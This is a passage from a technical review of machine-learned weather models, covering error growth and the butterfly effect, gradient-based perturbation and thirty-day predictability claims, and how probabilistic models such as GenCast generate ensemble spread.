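| Network with slow variables only, 36-minute step | Slow variables | 3.05 ± 1.84 | 27 hours |
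| Network with slow variables only, 6-hour step | Slow variables | 2.81 ± 1.59 | 30 hours |

In the true system, errors in the slow variables grow as fast as those in the fast variables, because the fast variables keep adding to them. Without the fast variables, errors grow about one-eighth as fast.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the network forecasts better without seeing the fast variables because it learns their average effect on the slow ones. It doesn't have to track 256 slightly wrong fast values, whose errors would soon spread. In a physics-based model, scientists have to write down this average effect themselves, and their simplified schemes are a leading source of forecast error.

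The slower error growth may also help explain why forty years of data are enough to train a weather model. In 1994, the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that forecasting by finding a close match in past weather would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Fast error growth is one reason such estimates are so high. Another is that this method needs a match for a whole weather map, while a network can combine local patterns and apply what it learned in one region to another.

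### What the toy system can decide

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that averaging cannot be the main cause, because networks trained on squared error reproduced the fast growth. This is convincing evidence that the loss function alone doesn't remove the growth. But a network given all 264 exact values has nothing to average over, because they determine the next state, whereas a network given only eight has to average, because many arrangements of the other 256 are compatible with those eight.

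Both explanations therefore involve much the same mechanism, in which the input only partly determines the outcome and training smooths over what is unknown. They differ on whether the information is missing because of errors in the analyses or because scales and variables were removed.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues have the better evidence on this question. They trained networks on exact states from Lorenz 96 and from PlaSim, the simplified climate model. The fast error growth was still missing when the data were coarse, so analysis errors are not needed to explain its absence. Analysis errors might still be enough to suppress the growth on their own. Adding errors of realistic size to the complete Lorenz 96 data and retraining the same networks would test this, but the preprint doesn't include that experiment.

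The two groups also expect different results from a future reanalysis detailed enough to contain individual storms. Selz and Craig doubt that it would bring back the butterfly effect, because even those analyses would have large errors. If coarse-graining is the main cause, such a reanalysis should bring back at least some of the fast growth.

### Pangu-Weather at four step lengths

Hassanzadeh and colleagues next looked for the same pattern in a real weather model, Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The model normally combines them to take as few steps as possible, so a 23-hour forecast uses three 6-hour steps, one 3-hour step and two 1-hour steps. The researchers instead ran each official network on its own, without retraining it.

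Small perturbations grew much faster with 1-hour steps than with 24-hour steps, nearly as they do in ICON, and the growth started at small scales and spread to larger ones. But the skilful lead time fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. A forecast counts as skilful while its anomaly correlation, the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from the seasonal normal, stays above 0.6. Here it is calculated for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, about five and a half kilometres up.

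All four networks learned from the same reanalysis, including its errors. If the fast growth in the 1-hour network is real, those errors cannot be what suppresses it in the 24-hour network. But the researchers call the growth only "butterfly-like", with good reason. It was not always strongest where rain fell, and at the smallest scales the spread eventually exceeded twice the energy in the reanalysis, which is the physical limit. The network was therefore producing wind variations that hardly exist in its training data.

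According to the methods section, the networks with short steps can behave unphysically near the poles, so the main results exclude latitudes beyond 60 degrees. This instability causes part of the fast growth at high latitudes, and the researchers say that separating it from learned behaviour needs further study.

Rounding is a less likely cause. The researchers used the same type of GPU throughout and kept it at single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. The lower-precision mode that sped up error growth in their control runs keeps only about three, so its rounding errors can exceed the smallest perturbation, which was 0.0001 on the scale of the network's inputs.

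### Twenty-four times as many steps

*Pangu-Weather* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, gives a simpler explanation for the loss of skill. Each step adds an error, and a seven-day forecast takes 168 steps with the 1-hour network but only seven with the 24-hour network. Even a 71-hour forecast, which takes eight steps, was much less accurate for some variables than a 72-hour forecast, which takes three. The paper also mentions that none of the four networks had fully converged when training ended. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) likewise describes a trade-off in which short steps capture changes within the day but accumulate more error.

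Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe no control for the number of steps, but their Lorenz 96 results show that taking more steps does not by itself produce fast error growth. For networks given only slow variables, the exponent was 3.05 with 36-minute steps and 2.81 with 6-hour steps, almost the same despite a tenfold difference in the number of steps. NeuralGCM also takes 1-hour steps and showed no fast growth on a CPU. However, it was trained on forecasts of up to five days, so training penalised accumulated errors, whereas Pangu's networks were trained on single steps.

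The loss of skill is harder to interpret. After a single 36-minute step, the Lorenz 96 network that used all the variables had an error of 0.038 in the slow ones, compared with 0.0056 for the network that used only the slow variables. The first network was nearly seven times worse before errors had time to grow, perhaps because it had to learn 264 variables with hidden layers the same size as the other network's. Its forecasts started from exact states, so a perfect copy of the equations would have made almost no error. The trade-off in this experiment comes from imperfect learning, which fast error growth then amplifies.

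For Pangu, accumulated step errors and fast error growth probably both reduce forecast skill, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Training a 1-hour network on forecasts several days long would help separate them. If its skill recovered while the fast error growth remained, the number of steps would have been the main reason for the drop to two days.

### Predicting the past

If coarse-graining removes the fastest processes, it should also make the past easier to recover. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather by swapping the input and target in the same data. One such network, trained on reanalysis data with 24-hour steps, was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, while an otherwise identical forward network was skilful up to 9.1 days into the future.

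Running the physical equations backwards fails almost immediately. When heat spreads along a rod, a temperature pattern fades as exp(−κk²t), where κ measures how easily heat spreads and k is larger for finer patterns. With time reversed, the factor becomes exp(+κk²t), so if a pattern normally loses half its strength in an hour, an error in it doubles every hour. An error in a pattern half as wide grows sixteenfold every hour.

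Chaotic systems with friction have a similar problem. Lorenz's three-variable system has Lyapunov exponents of about 0.91, 0 and −14.57. Reversing time flips their signs, so the fastest growth rate is 16 times higher backwards than forwards. The two-scale system reaches values of 10¹⁰ in less than one unit of time when run backwards.

A network avoids this because it learns which states usually came before the present one instead of running the equations backwards. Suppose tomorrow's temperature anomaly is 0.9 times today's plus a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Dividing today's anomaly by 0.9 to recover yesterday's would magnify errors. But over a long record, the best guess for yesterday's anomaly is also 0.9 times today's, and it is just as accurate as the best guess for tomorrow's. Hassanzadeh and colleagues use a continuous version of this example to show that a steady random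 process can look the same forwards and backwards in time. Coarse data behave partly like such a process because the effects of the missing small scales look random.

The networks can predict the past without violating the second law of thermodynamics because their training data lack the scales at which friction most strongly erases information about the past. The Lorenz 96 results support this explanation. A network trained only on slow variables at six-hour intervals predicted the past skilfully, but when the data included all variables at 36-minute intervals, the predictions blew up, much as the equations do when run backward.

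The researchers attribute the remaining gap between 9.1 and 6.5 days, a ratio of 1.4, to irreversibility that coarse-graining did not remove. If they are right, the ratio should be larger in the tropics, where heating and friction in storms are stronger. It was 1.53 there, compared with 1.35 in the northern middle latitudes and 1.39 in the southern. PlaSim showed the same pattern in most tests, but not for low-level winds.

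### Forecast skill or realistic error growth

For large-scale weather a few days ahead, a network trained on coarse data seems to work better, at least with current training methods. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compare training on coarse data to the way many physics-based models leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computation and barely affect the weather. But the small, fast motions missing from the training data do affect it, and the researchers ask whether their absence is one reason learned models have trouble with unprecedented extremes.

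Restoring the fast growth would be difficult. Selz and Craig suggest training a model on physics-based ensembles that start from tiny perturbations, but this would work only for perturbations of that size and would have little practical use. A single long, detailed simulation would provide exact states to learn from, but it would probably have to be impractically long, and the network would learn to imitate the simulator, not the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose representing the missing scales with random terms and a memory of earlier states, but they have not yet tested this in a weather model.

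The missing physics may matter more in climate simulations, which run long after the starting state has stopped having any influence. They need to reproduce the statistics of the weather and respond correctly to changes such as rising carbon dioxide. Yet learned climate models often train on even coarser data, with grid spacings of about 100 kilometres and sometimes only daily averages. A high score on ten-day forecasts is weak evidence that such a model would respond correctly to a warmer world.

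The evidence so far is mixed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fabrizio Falasca in which idealised learned models with missing variables failed to reproduce the response to external forcing. They also cite a learned model, trained on coarse output from a 3-kilometre simulation, that closely reproduced the simulation's main climate statistics. Matching the climate in the training data is easier than predicting a different one, so the concern is reasonable, but the direct evidence for it still comes from idealised models.

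## Perturbations computed by gradient, and the claim of thirty-day forecasts

Besides testing random perturbations, researchers can calculate which change to a learned weather model's starting state would most worsen or most improve a later forecast. Two researchers at the University of Washington searched for the changes that would most improve GraphCast's forecasts and concluded that the weather may be predictable for more than thirty days, about twice the usual estimate.

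### Differentiating through a forecast

Software for training neural networks can calculate the slope of every operation in a network and combine these slopes to find how the end of a rollout depends on its start. Suppose a forecast of a single number takes three steps, with local slopes of 2, 0.5 and 3. A small change in the starting value changes the result by 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 times as much. If the error at the end rises by 4 for each unit increase in the result, it rises by 4 × 3 = 12 for each unit increase in the starting value, and this rate of 12 is the gradient.

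In a real model each slope is a matrix, because every output value depends on many input values. The software starts from the final error and works back one step at a time, so one forward run and one backward run give the gradient for every starting value. The starting state of GraphCast's one-degree version has 10.8 million numbers, so testing them one by one would take 10.8 million forecasts.

Meteorologists have long calculated such gradients for physics-based models using a separately written program called an adjoint model, which assumes that small changes grow in proportion to their starting size. Vonich and Hakim (2025) write in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* that this assumption makes adjoint models unreliable beyond about five days. Calculating gradients for learned models doesn't require a separate program or this assumption.

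### Finding the most damaging change

A search for the most damaging perturbation needs a size limit, because a large enough change would ruin any forecast. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, write the problem as

maximise J(p) = ‖M(X₀ + p) − M(X₀)‖, subject to ‖p‖ ≤ δ.

Here X₀ is the starting state, p is the perturbation, M is the model run for a fixed number of days and δ is the largest size allowed for p. The double bars stand for a measure of energy that combines differences in wind, temperature and surface pressure. In this measure, a temperature difference of one degree counts as much as a wind difference of about 1.9 metres per second.

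The search starts from a random perturbation. In each iteration, the program runs the model with and without the perturbation, calculates J, and backpropagates to find the gradient of J with respect to the perturbation. It then moves the perturbation in the direction that raises J and shrinks it if it has become too large.

One iteration can be done by hand when the state has only two numbers. Suppose a perturbation (a, b) changes the forecast by 2a + 0.5b, J is the square of that change, and a² + b² may not exceed 1. Starting from (0.6, 0.8), the forecast changes by 1.6 and J is 2.56. The gradient is 2 × 1.6 × (2, 0.5) = (6.4, 1.6). Adding a quarter of it to the perturbation gives (2.2, 1.2), whose length is 2.5. Dividing by that length gives (0.88, 0.48), and J rises to 3.98. The maximum is 4.25, so one iteration achieves most of the possible increase. Pu and colleagues used 200 iterations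 for each cyclone.

The forecast in this example responds in strict proportion to the perturbation, so the difference between the two runs is Lp, where L is a fixed matrix. The perturbation that grows most is the leading singular vector of L. A larger δ makes this perturbation bigger without changing its shape. ECMWF uses singular vectors to perturb the starting states of its operational ensemble.

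A conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP) solves the same problem with the full model in place of L, and its shape can change with δ. Both kinds of perturbation are specific to one starting state and one forecast length, whereas a Lyapunov exponent is an average over a long trajectory.

### Typhoons and a winter storm

Pu and colleagues calculated five-day CNOPs for twelve western North Pacific tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2023. They used FuXi, a learned weather model, and set δ to about the size of real analysis errors. J measured the difference between the two forecasts in a ten-degree square around the storm's predicted position on day five.

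In the unperturbed forecast, Typhoon Chanthu moved northwest, passed south of Taiwan and then turned north. The CNOP cooled the air just south of the storm's centre and strengthened the edge of the subtropical high, a large area of high pressure that steers typhoons. It also weakened a trough of low pressure far away over western China. These changes would all hinder the storm's northward movement, so the sensitive regions make physical sense. The perturbed storm went west, and after five days it was more than 1,400 kilometres from its position in the unperturbed forecast.

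The researchers then put the same perturbation into WRF, a physics-based regional model, and the storm again ended up more than 1,400 kilometres off. Across all twelve cyclones, the CNOPs changed the forecasts more than random noise of the same size did, in both WRF and FuXi. They also had a larger effect than perturbations made from the errors of earlier forecasts. This is good evidence that FuXi has learned something real about how large errors grow. It doesn't show that these perturbations have the largest possible effect in WRF, because nobody ran the search on WRF itself.

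The shape of the CNOP depended strongly on its permitted size. With a quarter of the standard δ, the perturbation for Chanthu stayed within about 600 kilometres of the storm and shifted it by less than 400 kilometres. With twice the standard δ, the perturbation reached western China and shifted the storm by about 1,600 kilometres. The shape also depended on the forecast length. A perturbation chosen for its effect after one day was concentrated near the storm's centre, and its effect on the track faded after two days.

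The most sensitive regions also differed between storms. They were near the core of Typhoon Chan-hom but in the distant surroundings of Typhoon Maysak. A forecasting centre that wanted to send aircraft to take extra measurements would therefore have to recalculate the regions for each storm. In *A Synergistic Approach*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) used several CNOPs of FuXi to build ensembles of cyclone forecasts.

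These results are consistent with the finding that learned models lack the butterfly effect. Pu and colleagues left moisture out of the perturbations and removed features smaller than about 200 kilometres from the gradient. They therefore tested how large errors grow on the scale of weather systems, and learned models reproduce that growth well.

The same caution applies to forecasts of Super Typhoon Khanun, which followed a zigzag track in 2023. *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Leung, 2026) reports that Pangu-Weather's forecasts of the track can be sensitive to initial perturbations under certain conditions, and presents this as evidence that the butterfly effect exists in such models. But a sensitive track shows only ordinary chaos unless smaller errors also grow faster. The conference abstract gives no growth rates and identifies no sensitive regions,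 so it can't settle either question.

In the 2025 paper *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Jorge Baño-Medina and colleagues studied Xynthia, a winter storm that struck western Europe in 2010. Vonich and Hakim cite the paper as another sensitivity study that needed no linear approximation. Pu and colleagues cite it when saying that the physical consistency of learned models is still under debate. Their own comparison with WRF is useful in that debate because it checks more than whether a map of sensitive regions looks plausible.

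A model's sensitivity is also a security risk. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, concluded that falsified observations could make models like GenCast predict extreme weather that is not coming, even when the changes are small enough to pass for ordinary measurement noise. A perturbation can therefore change a forecast greatly without correcting the model's input or revealing anything about the real atmosphere, which also matters for the thirty-day claim.

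### Starting states fitted to later weather

Vonich and Hakim reversed the search. They looked for the starting state from which GraphCast would best reproduce the weather that actually followed, as recorded in ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. Each iteration changes the starting state x by

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η ∂L/∂xᵢ,

where L is the average squared error over the whole forecast and η sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes the error fall. In practice, they used a refined version of this rule and lengthened the forecast gradually, because the gradient becomes hard to follow over long periods.

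They had first tried this on the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, where it cut the squared error at day ten by 85%. The larger study used two starting times a day throughout 2020, 732 in all, and fitted each starting state to the following 14 days. The squared error at day ten fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. The typical error is the square root of the squared error, so an 86% cut leaves about 37% of the typical error.

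Longer forecasts need finer adjustments to the starting state. If differences double once a day, a change that matters on day 32 has to start about four billion (2³²) times smaller. Single precision is too coarse for this, so Vonich and Hakim switched to double precision for 61 of the starting dates and fitted those to 32 days, the most their GPU memory allowed. On day 15, the fitted forecasts were about as accurate as ordinary ones on day 5. They stayed useful, with an anomaly correlation above 0.6, until day 27.5, and kept some detectable skill until day 33.

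Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because calculating the starting state for 1 January requires data on the weather of the following days, which a forecast is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim say that they have no way of finding such states in real time. All 27.5 days of useful skill lie within the 32 days of weather data that the program had already used.

The forecasts fitted to 14 days are real predictions from day 14 onwards. In that period their error grew much as it does early in an ordinary forecast, and their advantage over the unfitted forecasts disappeared near day 30. One would expect roughly the same from a new forecast started on day 14 from a good analysis.

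The slow error growth inside the fitted period probably also comes from the fitting, which uses the later weather and so can remove the parts of the error that would have grown fastest. Between days 2.5 and 14, the error doubled only every 5.8 days. But when Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from pairs of nearly identical states, the differences doubled about once a day after an initial decline.

### Correcting the analysis or the model

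A fitted starting state can improve a forecast either because it is closer to the true atmosphere than ERA5 was, or because it contains an error that cancels one of GraphCast's own. A better forecast therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the fitted state is more accurate than ERA5.

Some evidence suggests that the fitting corrected real errors in the analysis. The changes were about as large as typical analysis errors, for example about a third of a degree in temperature at a height of 1.5 km. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather balloon measurements indicate that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. However, adding the average change to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. Most of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date.

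Vonich and Hakim tested the fitted states in Pangu-Weather, which has a different design. If the states were simply closer to the truth, Pangu's forecasts should improve too. They did on average, but the gain peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu had gained about as much as GraphCast in the earlier heatwave study, but that single case was misleading.

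The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pangu. It accepts only one of the two successive states that GraphCast uses, has no input for vertical motion, and runs on a finer grid, so the researchers had to interpolate. In the first version of the paper, they took the figures as a rough sign that model error outweighed analysis error by two to one. They were right to drop this estimate from a later version, because a transfer test with these limitations cannot measure the ratio. Errors that both models learned from ERA5 could also make some false corrections transfer.

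In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) make the ambiguity much clearer by leaving the starting state unchanged and fitting the model instead. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds a small correction to a network's weights. A weight matrix W becomes W + cBA, where c is a constant and B and A are narrow matrices with few adjustable numbers. They fitted a separate correction for each of 36 starting dates in 2017.

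With about 90,000 adjustable numbers, a quarter of one per cent of GraphCast's total, this also cut the ten-day error by 86%. With only 1,536, it cut the error by 71%. Changing the model can therefore fit the forecast to the later weather about as well as changing the starting state can, so a large reduction in error is almost no evidence of which of them was wrong.

They fitted the starting state and GraphCast's weights together to separate the two, using Pangu as a check. The program accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu's forecast as well as GraphCast's. If only GraphCast's forecast improved, the program changed GraphCast's weights instead. The table gives the average reduction in the unsquared error of the 500-hectopascal height over ten days.

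| Forecast | Without the referee | With the referee |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, fitted starting state only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, same starting state | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, fitted starting state and weights | – | 75% |

With the referee, more than half of GraphCast's gain from the starting state disappeared, while Pangu's gain rose. This suggests that most of the original improvement was specific to GraphCast. The 21% gain in Pangu is more likely to reflect better starting data, though only independent observations could confirm this. Part of the referee's benefit came from stopping the fitting before it went too far. On half of the dates, Pangu did better with ordinary fitting stopped at the right moment than with the referee.

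The corrected weights also don't isolate GraphCast's faults. Without the matching starting state, they improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse on the fifth. Vonich and Hakim think the weights may have been overfitted, meaning they matched the details of one sequence of weather without capturing anything general.

In a last experiment, they fitted new weights for every day of the forecast. This cut GraphCast's squared error over the ten days by 87%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting state. They do not know where useful correction ends and overfitting begins, and they write that this result makes them less certain that their thirty-day forecasts were evidence of a longer predictability limit.

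### The dispute over the two-week limit

The claim would face another objection even if every fitted state were a perfect analysis. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, concluded that learned models "incorrectly suggest unlimited atmospheric predictability". In their later experiments, GraphCast's fast early error growth came from numerical noise. If rapid error growth in small-scale motions limits forecasts to two weeks, a model without that growth cannot show whether the limit exists.

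Vonich and Hakim reply in the later version of their first paper. They accept that GraphCast lacks the rapid growth but point out that they compared its forecasts with the real atmosphere, not with another run of the same model. As they understand the prevailing theory, no starting state should give a skilful forecast beyond about two weeks, yet they found states that did on every date they tried. They conclude that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly, in which case the missing growth might not be a defect in learned models.

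The reply is somewhat persuasive, because a model with badly wrong large-scale behaviour could hardly follow the real weather for four weeks from any starting state. But Lorenz's argument is about how long two similar states of the atmosphere stay similar. It does not rule out that someone who already knows the weather could find a model state that follows it for longer than that.

Lorenz's doubling rule shows the difference. Let heads stand for a value below one half and tails for a value above it. The starting value 0.3 then reproduces the tosses heads, tails, tails, because the rule gives the sequence 0.3, 0.6, 0.8. Any run of thirty tosses also has a starting value that reproduces it, within a range about a billionth wide. Finding that value after the tosses doesn't make coins predictable.

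GraphCast is far less flexible than this rule. In the 14-day experiment, the program adjusted two atmospheric states to match 56, so it had 28 target values for every value it could change. The error also levelled off, and even ten times as many iterations hardly reduced it further. These constraints are weaker than the ratio suggests, because the weather at any place is similar to the weather nearby and six hours later.

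Vonich and Hakim also consider whether their method resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone tunes an input to fool a network. They argue that attackers maximise error, whereas their method minimises it. This is their weakest argument, because an attacker who wants a forecast of a false hurricane also minimises an error, the distance between the network's forecast and the one they want. The average pattern of the corrections is better evidence because it makes physical sense, but it accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

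The Lorenz 96 networks of Hassanzadeh and colleagues also weaken the suggestion that the missing growth is not a defect. They forecast well without the fast growth of the true equations, so a learned model's good large-scale forecasts don't show that the real system lacks this growth.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Researchers traditionally define the limit of predictability as the time when two almost identical states have become as different as two random ones. Vonich and Hakim define it as the time after which changing the starting state no longer reduces the error of a single forecast. Their limit can be much later because their definition allows the starting state to be chosen using later weather.

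The limit also depends on what is being predicted. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, notes that the two-week figure traditionally refers to the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, a smooth, large-scale quantity. Rainfall from smaller storm systems is predictable for only a day or two. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* argues that the two-week limit applies to the full state of the atmosphere and that slowly changing planetary patterns could be predictable for longer. The paper suggests that GraphCast's fitted starting states may favour such patterns but does not test this.

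Physics-based models also allow for a limit somewhat above two weeks. Vonich and Hakim trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from a model in which errors doubled every five days. They also cite simulations by Falko Judt, with grids fine enough to represent storms, in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. A limit of somewhat more than two weeks for large-scale weather is quite plausible, but a thirty-day limit would need stronger evidence than forecasts fitted to the weather they predict.

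A more direct test would replace ERA5 with a long simulation from ICON, whose predictability limit is about 12 to 13 days. If researchers could also fit GraphCast's starting states so that it followed ICON for thirty days, that would show such fits are compatible with a two-week limit. If the fits failed after two weeks with ICON but succeeded with the real atmosphere, Vonich and Hakim would have a much stronger case.

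## How probabilistic weather models produce their spread

To estimate the chance of a storm, a forecaster needs runs that differ from each other by about as much as the forecast is likely to be wrong. According to *WeatherBench 2* (2023), the 50 perturbed members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble differ because they start from slightly different states and because the model randomly changes the effects of small-scale processes during each run. Pangu-Weather, a learned model, has no such randomness. To get an ensemble from a model like it, researchers have to perturb its starting state, build randomness into the network or train several networks.

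### Spread and error

Forecasters check an ensemble by comparing its spread with its error:

ratio = √(mean variance of the members) / √(mean squared error of the ensemble mean).

Both averages cover many places and dates. In an ideal ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member, so it lies about as far from the ensemble mean as the members do, and the ratio is close to 1.

If the ratio is below 1, the ensemble has too little spread and its users will underestimate the risk of extreme weather. Suppose a port has to stop its cranes when the wind exceeds 25 metres per second. The ensemble mean for tomorrow is 17, and such forecasts are typically wrong by 4. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of exceeding the limit is 2.3%, so about one member in fifty should show a wind that strong. An ensemble with half the proper spread would put the chance at 0.003%, and almost certainly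 none of its members would show it. If stopping the cranes costs a hundredth of the damage it prevents, the port should stop them whenever the chance is above 1%, but this ensemble would lead it to keep them running.

A ratio of 1 doesn't make an ensemble useful. An ensemble of fifty weather maps from the same calendar day in past years would have a ratio near 1, although it contains no information about this year's weather. The ratio can also be near 1 when the spread is too large on some days and too small on others, because the two cancel out.

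### Perturbing a model that has no randomness

Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, perturbed Pangu-Weather's starting state in three ways. The first added independent random noise at every grid point, scaled to 0.1% of each variable's normal variation. The second added a scaled-down difference between two past weather maps from the same month in different years, which keeps wind and pressure roughly in balance. The third used the perturbed starting states from ECMWF's ensemble.

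Chen and colleagues, summarising the work, report that the differences between past maps gave the best probabilistic scores, but that all three methods underestimated the uncertainty. Bülte and colleagues point out that all such methods account for errors in the starting state but not for errors in the model. If Pangu moves every storm too slowly, all the members will be late, and the spread will not reflect this error.

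*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's paper on GenCast, reports the same problem. The team also trained a version of GenCast without its random sampling and perturbed its starting states instead. This ensemble had a ratio well below 1, while GenCast's was only slightly below 1. Because the two models share an architecture, the comparison is good evidence that the random sampling made the difference.

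### How GenCast turns noise into weather

GenCast is a diffusion model. For each 12-hour step, it draws new random noise over the globe, refines it in 20 stages into a predicted change in the weather, and adds that change to the previous state.

The network that removes the noise learns by minimising squared error, which usually favours a blurred average. GenCast avoids the blur by removing the noise in stages. Take again the case in which west and east winds of 10 metres per second are equally likely, with west counted as positive. Suppose the noisy candidate at some stage is 5. If the noise typically has a size of 20, either wind could easily have produced that candidate, and the best estimate is a west wind of only 1.2. Once the noise is down to 5, the underlying wind is almost certainly west, and the best estimate is 9.6. The early noise therefore pushes the candidate towards one outcome,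 and the later stages bring it closer to that outcome.

In the published tests, all 50 members start from the same two ERA5 states, so the spread comes entirely from the noise. The preprint, *GenCast* (2023), also used perturbed starting states and found they made almost no difference to the scores. *ArchesWeatherGen*, a paper on a similar model, explains this by the training data, which are analyses that already contain errors. In theory, the network's distribution of possible next states therefore already includes the effect of those errors.

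The test may be somewhat unfair to perturbed starts, however, because the researchers scored the forecasts against ERA5, which also supplied the unperturbed starting states. Price and colleagues acknowledge that scoring against analyses gives no credit for representing uncertainty in the starting state. Diffusion doesn't guarantee enough spread, and ArchesWeatherGen needed further measures to get it.

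### A score that rewards the right amount of spread

Other models learn their spread by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole ensemble with one observation:

CRPS = mean|x − y| − ½ mean|x − x′|.

Here y is the observation, and x and x′ are ensemble members. The second average covers all pairs, including each member paired with itself. Lower scores are better, and the score for a single forecast is the absolute error.

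Suppose the observed temperature is 6 degrees and an ensemble has two members, at 2 and 6. Their distances from the observation are 4 and 0, which average 2. The four pairs of members differ by 0, 4, 4 and 0, which also average 2. The score is the first average minus half the second, or 2 − 1 = 1. If both members are at 4, their average distance is again 2, but they don't differ, so the score is 2. The two ensembles have the same mean, but the first gets the better, lower score because its members differ.

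Members that are too far apart also score badly on average, because the first term grows faster than the second. The true distribution of outcomes gets the best expected score. In the wind example, the forecast of no wind, which was the best available under squared error, always scores 10, while an ensemble divided equally between the two possible outcomes scores 10 − 5 = 5.

Training often uses only two members per example, and a score computed from so few is a biased estimate of the score for the distribution they come from. A "fair" version of the score corrects for this by not pairing any member with itself. The members at 2 and 6 then score 0, and the two at 4 still score 2. The fair score is zero whenever the observation lies between the two members. A network can't get a zero every time by placing one member far to each side, because it draws both independently from the same distribution.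 If that distribution is too wide, both members will often land far away on the same side.

### Noise inside the network

Three of the models that Chen and colleagues compared use the CRPS in training. AIFS-ENS is ECMWF's learned ensemble model, FourCastNet 3 is a later member of the FourCastNet series, and the third is a version of NeuralGCM with random inputs. The table shows how they differ from GenCast.

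| Model | Random input | Where it enters | What training minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Noise with no pattern in space, new at every step | The first draft of the next state | Squared error in removing noise |
| AIFS-ENS | Independent noise at each point of an internal grid | The transformer in the middle of the network | A score based on the CRPS |
| FourCastNet 3 | Fields with fixed correlations in space and time | An extra field inside the network | CRPS at each grid point and at each wavelength |
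| NeuralGCM | Fields with learned correlations in space and time | The network that reads the starting state, and the one for clouds, rain and radiation | CRPS at each grid point, and at wavelengths above 500 km |

The CRPS at single points doesn't measure whether neighbouring places vary together, a weakness that the scores by wavelength address. For two wind farms that each have an uncertainty of 10 megawatts, the uncertainty in their total output is about 14 megawatts if their errors are unrelated, but 20 if the errors always go together. An ensemble could have a perfect score at each farm and still give the wrong uncertainty for the total.

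### Large scales and small scales

Chen and colleagues ran 50 members of each model for five days from 26 June 2021 and compared the winds at 500 hectopascals with those in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They split the difference kinetic energy by wavelength.

At wavelengths of 4,000 and 40,000 kilometres, the learned ensembles behaved realistically. NeuralGCM, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 started with less spread than ECMWF's ensemble, but their spread was similar after about 12 hours and remained so. GenCast's spread was similar to that of ECMWF's ensemble from its first output.

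At the 400-kilometre scale, the spread of ECMWF's ensemble was saturated from the start because its starting states were already so uncertain. GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 started at about the same level, so their spread could not grow either. Only NeuralGCM started well below that level, with less than a tenth of the difference kinetic energy. Its spread should then have grown quickly, but it shrank for a few hours and levelled off.

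The paper's general conclusion that these models struggle with the fast growth of small errors therefore rests mainly on NeuralGCM, whose difficulty may come from its own design. Its grid can barely represent waves of 400 kilometres, and the wavelength-based part of its training score excluded waves shorter than 500 kilometres because the model's physics-based core filters out short waves to remain stable.

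Over four and a half days, the winds themselves in ECMWF's ensemble lost energy at small scales and gained it at the largest scales. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of upscale transfer, in which small motions pass energy to larger ones. NeuralGCM showed a similar but weaker loss at small scales. Small-scale energy hardly changed overall in FourCastNet 3 and rose in GenCast and AIFS-ENS.

The rise clearly departs from the physics-based model, but the evidence for missing upscale transfer is less direct, because a fall in energy at one scale doesn't show where the energy went. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about another study of GenCast, attributes the same kind of fall in ECMWF's models to dissipation, the loss of motion to friction. Researchers would have to calculate the flow of energy between scales to distinguish upscale transfer from dissipation.

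*A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole of 2021, so its results depend much less on one start date. At wavelengths below about 400 kilometres, GenCast's winds had equal amounts of rotating and spreading motion, as random noise would, and the sharp edges of the jet stream gave way to a grainy pattern. The same excess of small-scale energy appeared in several versions of GenCast and in AIFS-ENS.

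The two studies' results differ at the largest scales. Kim and colleagues found that GenCast's spread grew too weakly at planetary scales, whereas Chen and colleagues found realistic growth even at 40,000 kilometres. The two groups used different heights and dates. A year of forecasts should be stronger evidence than forecasts from a single start time. Both groups found that GenCast does well at the scale of ordinary high- and low-pressure systems.

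Both groups suspect that the injected noise affects how realistic the forecasts' energy is at small scales. GenCast and AIFS-ENS use noise with no spatial pattern, while FourCastNet 3 uses spatially correlated noise and had more realistic small-scale energy. This explanation is plausible but not yet tested, because the models also differ in architecture and training score. Training one network twice and changing only the noise would be a better test.

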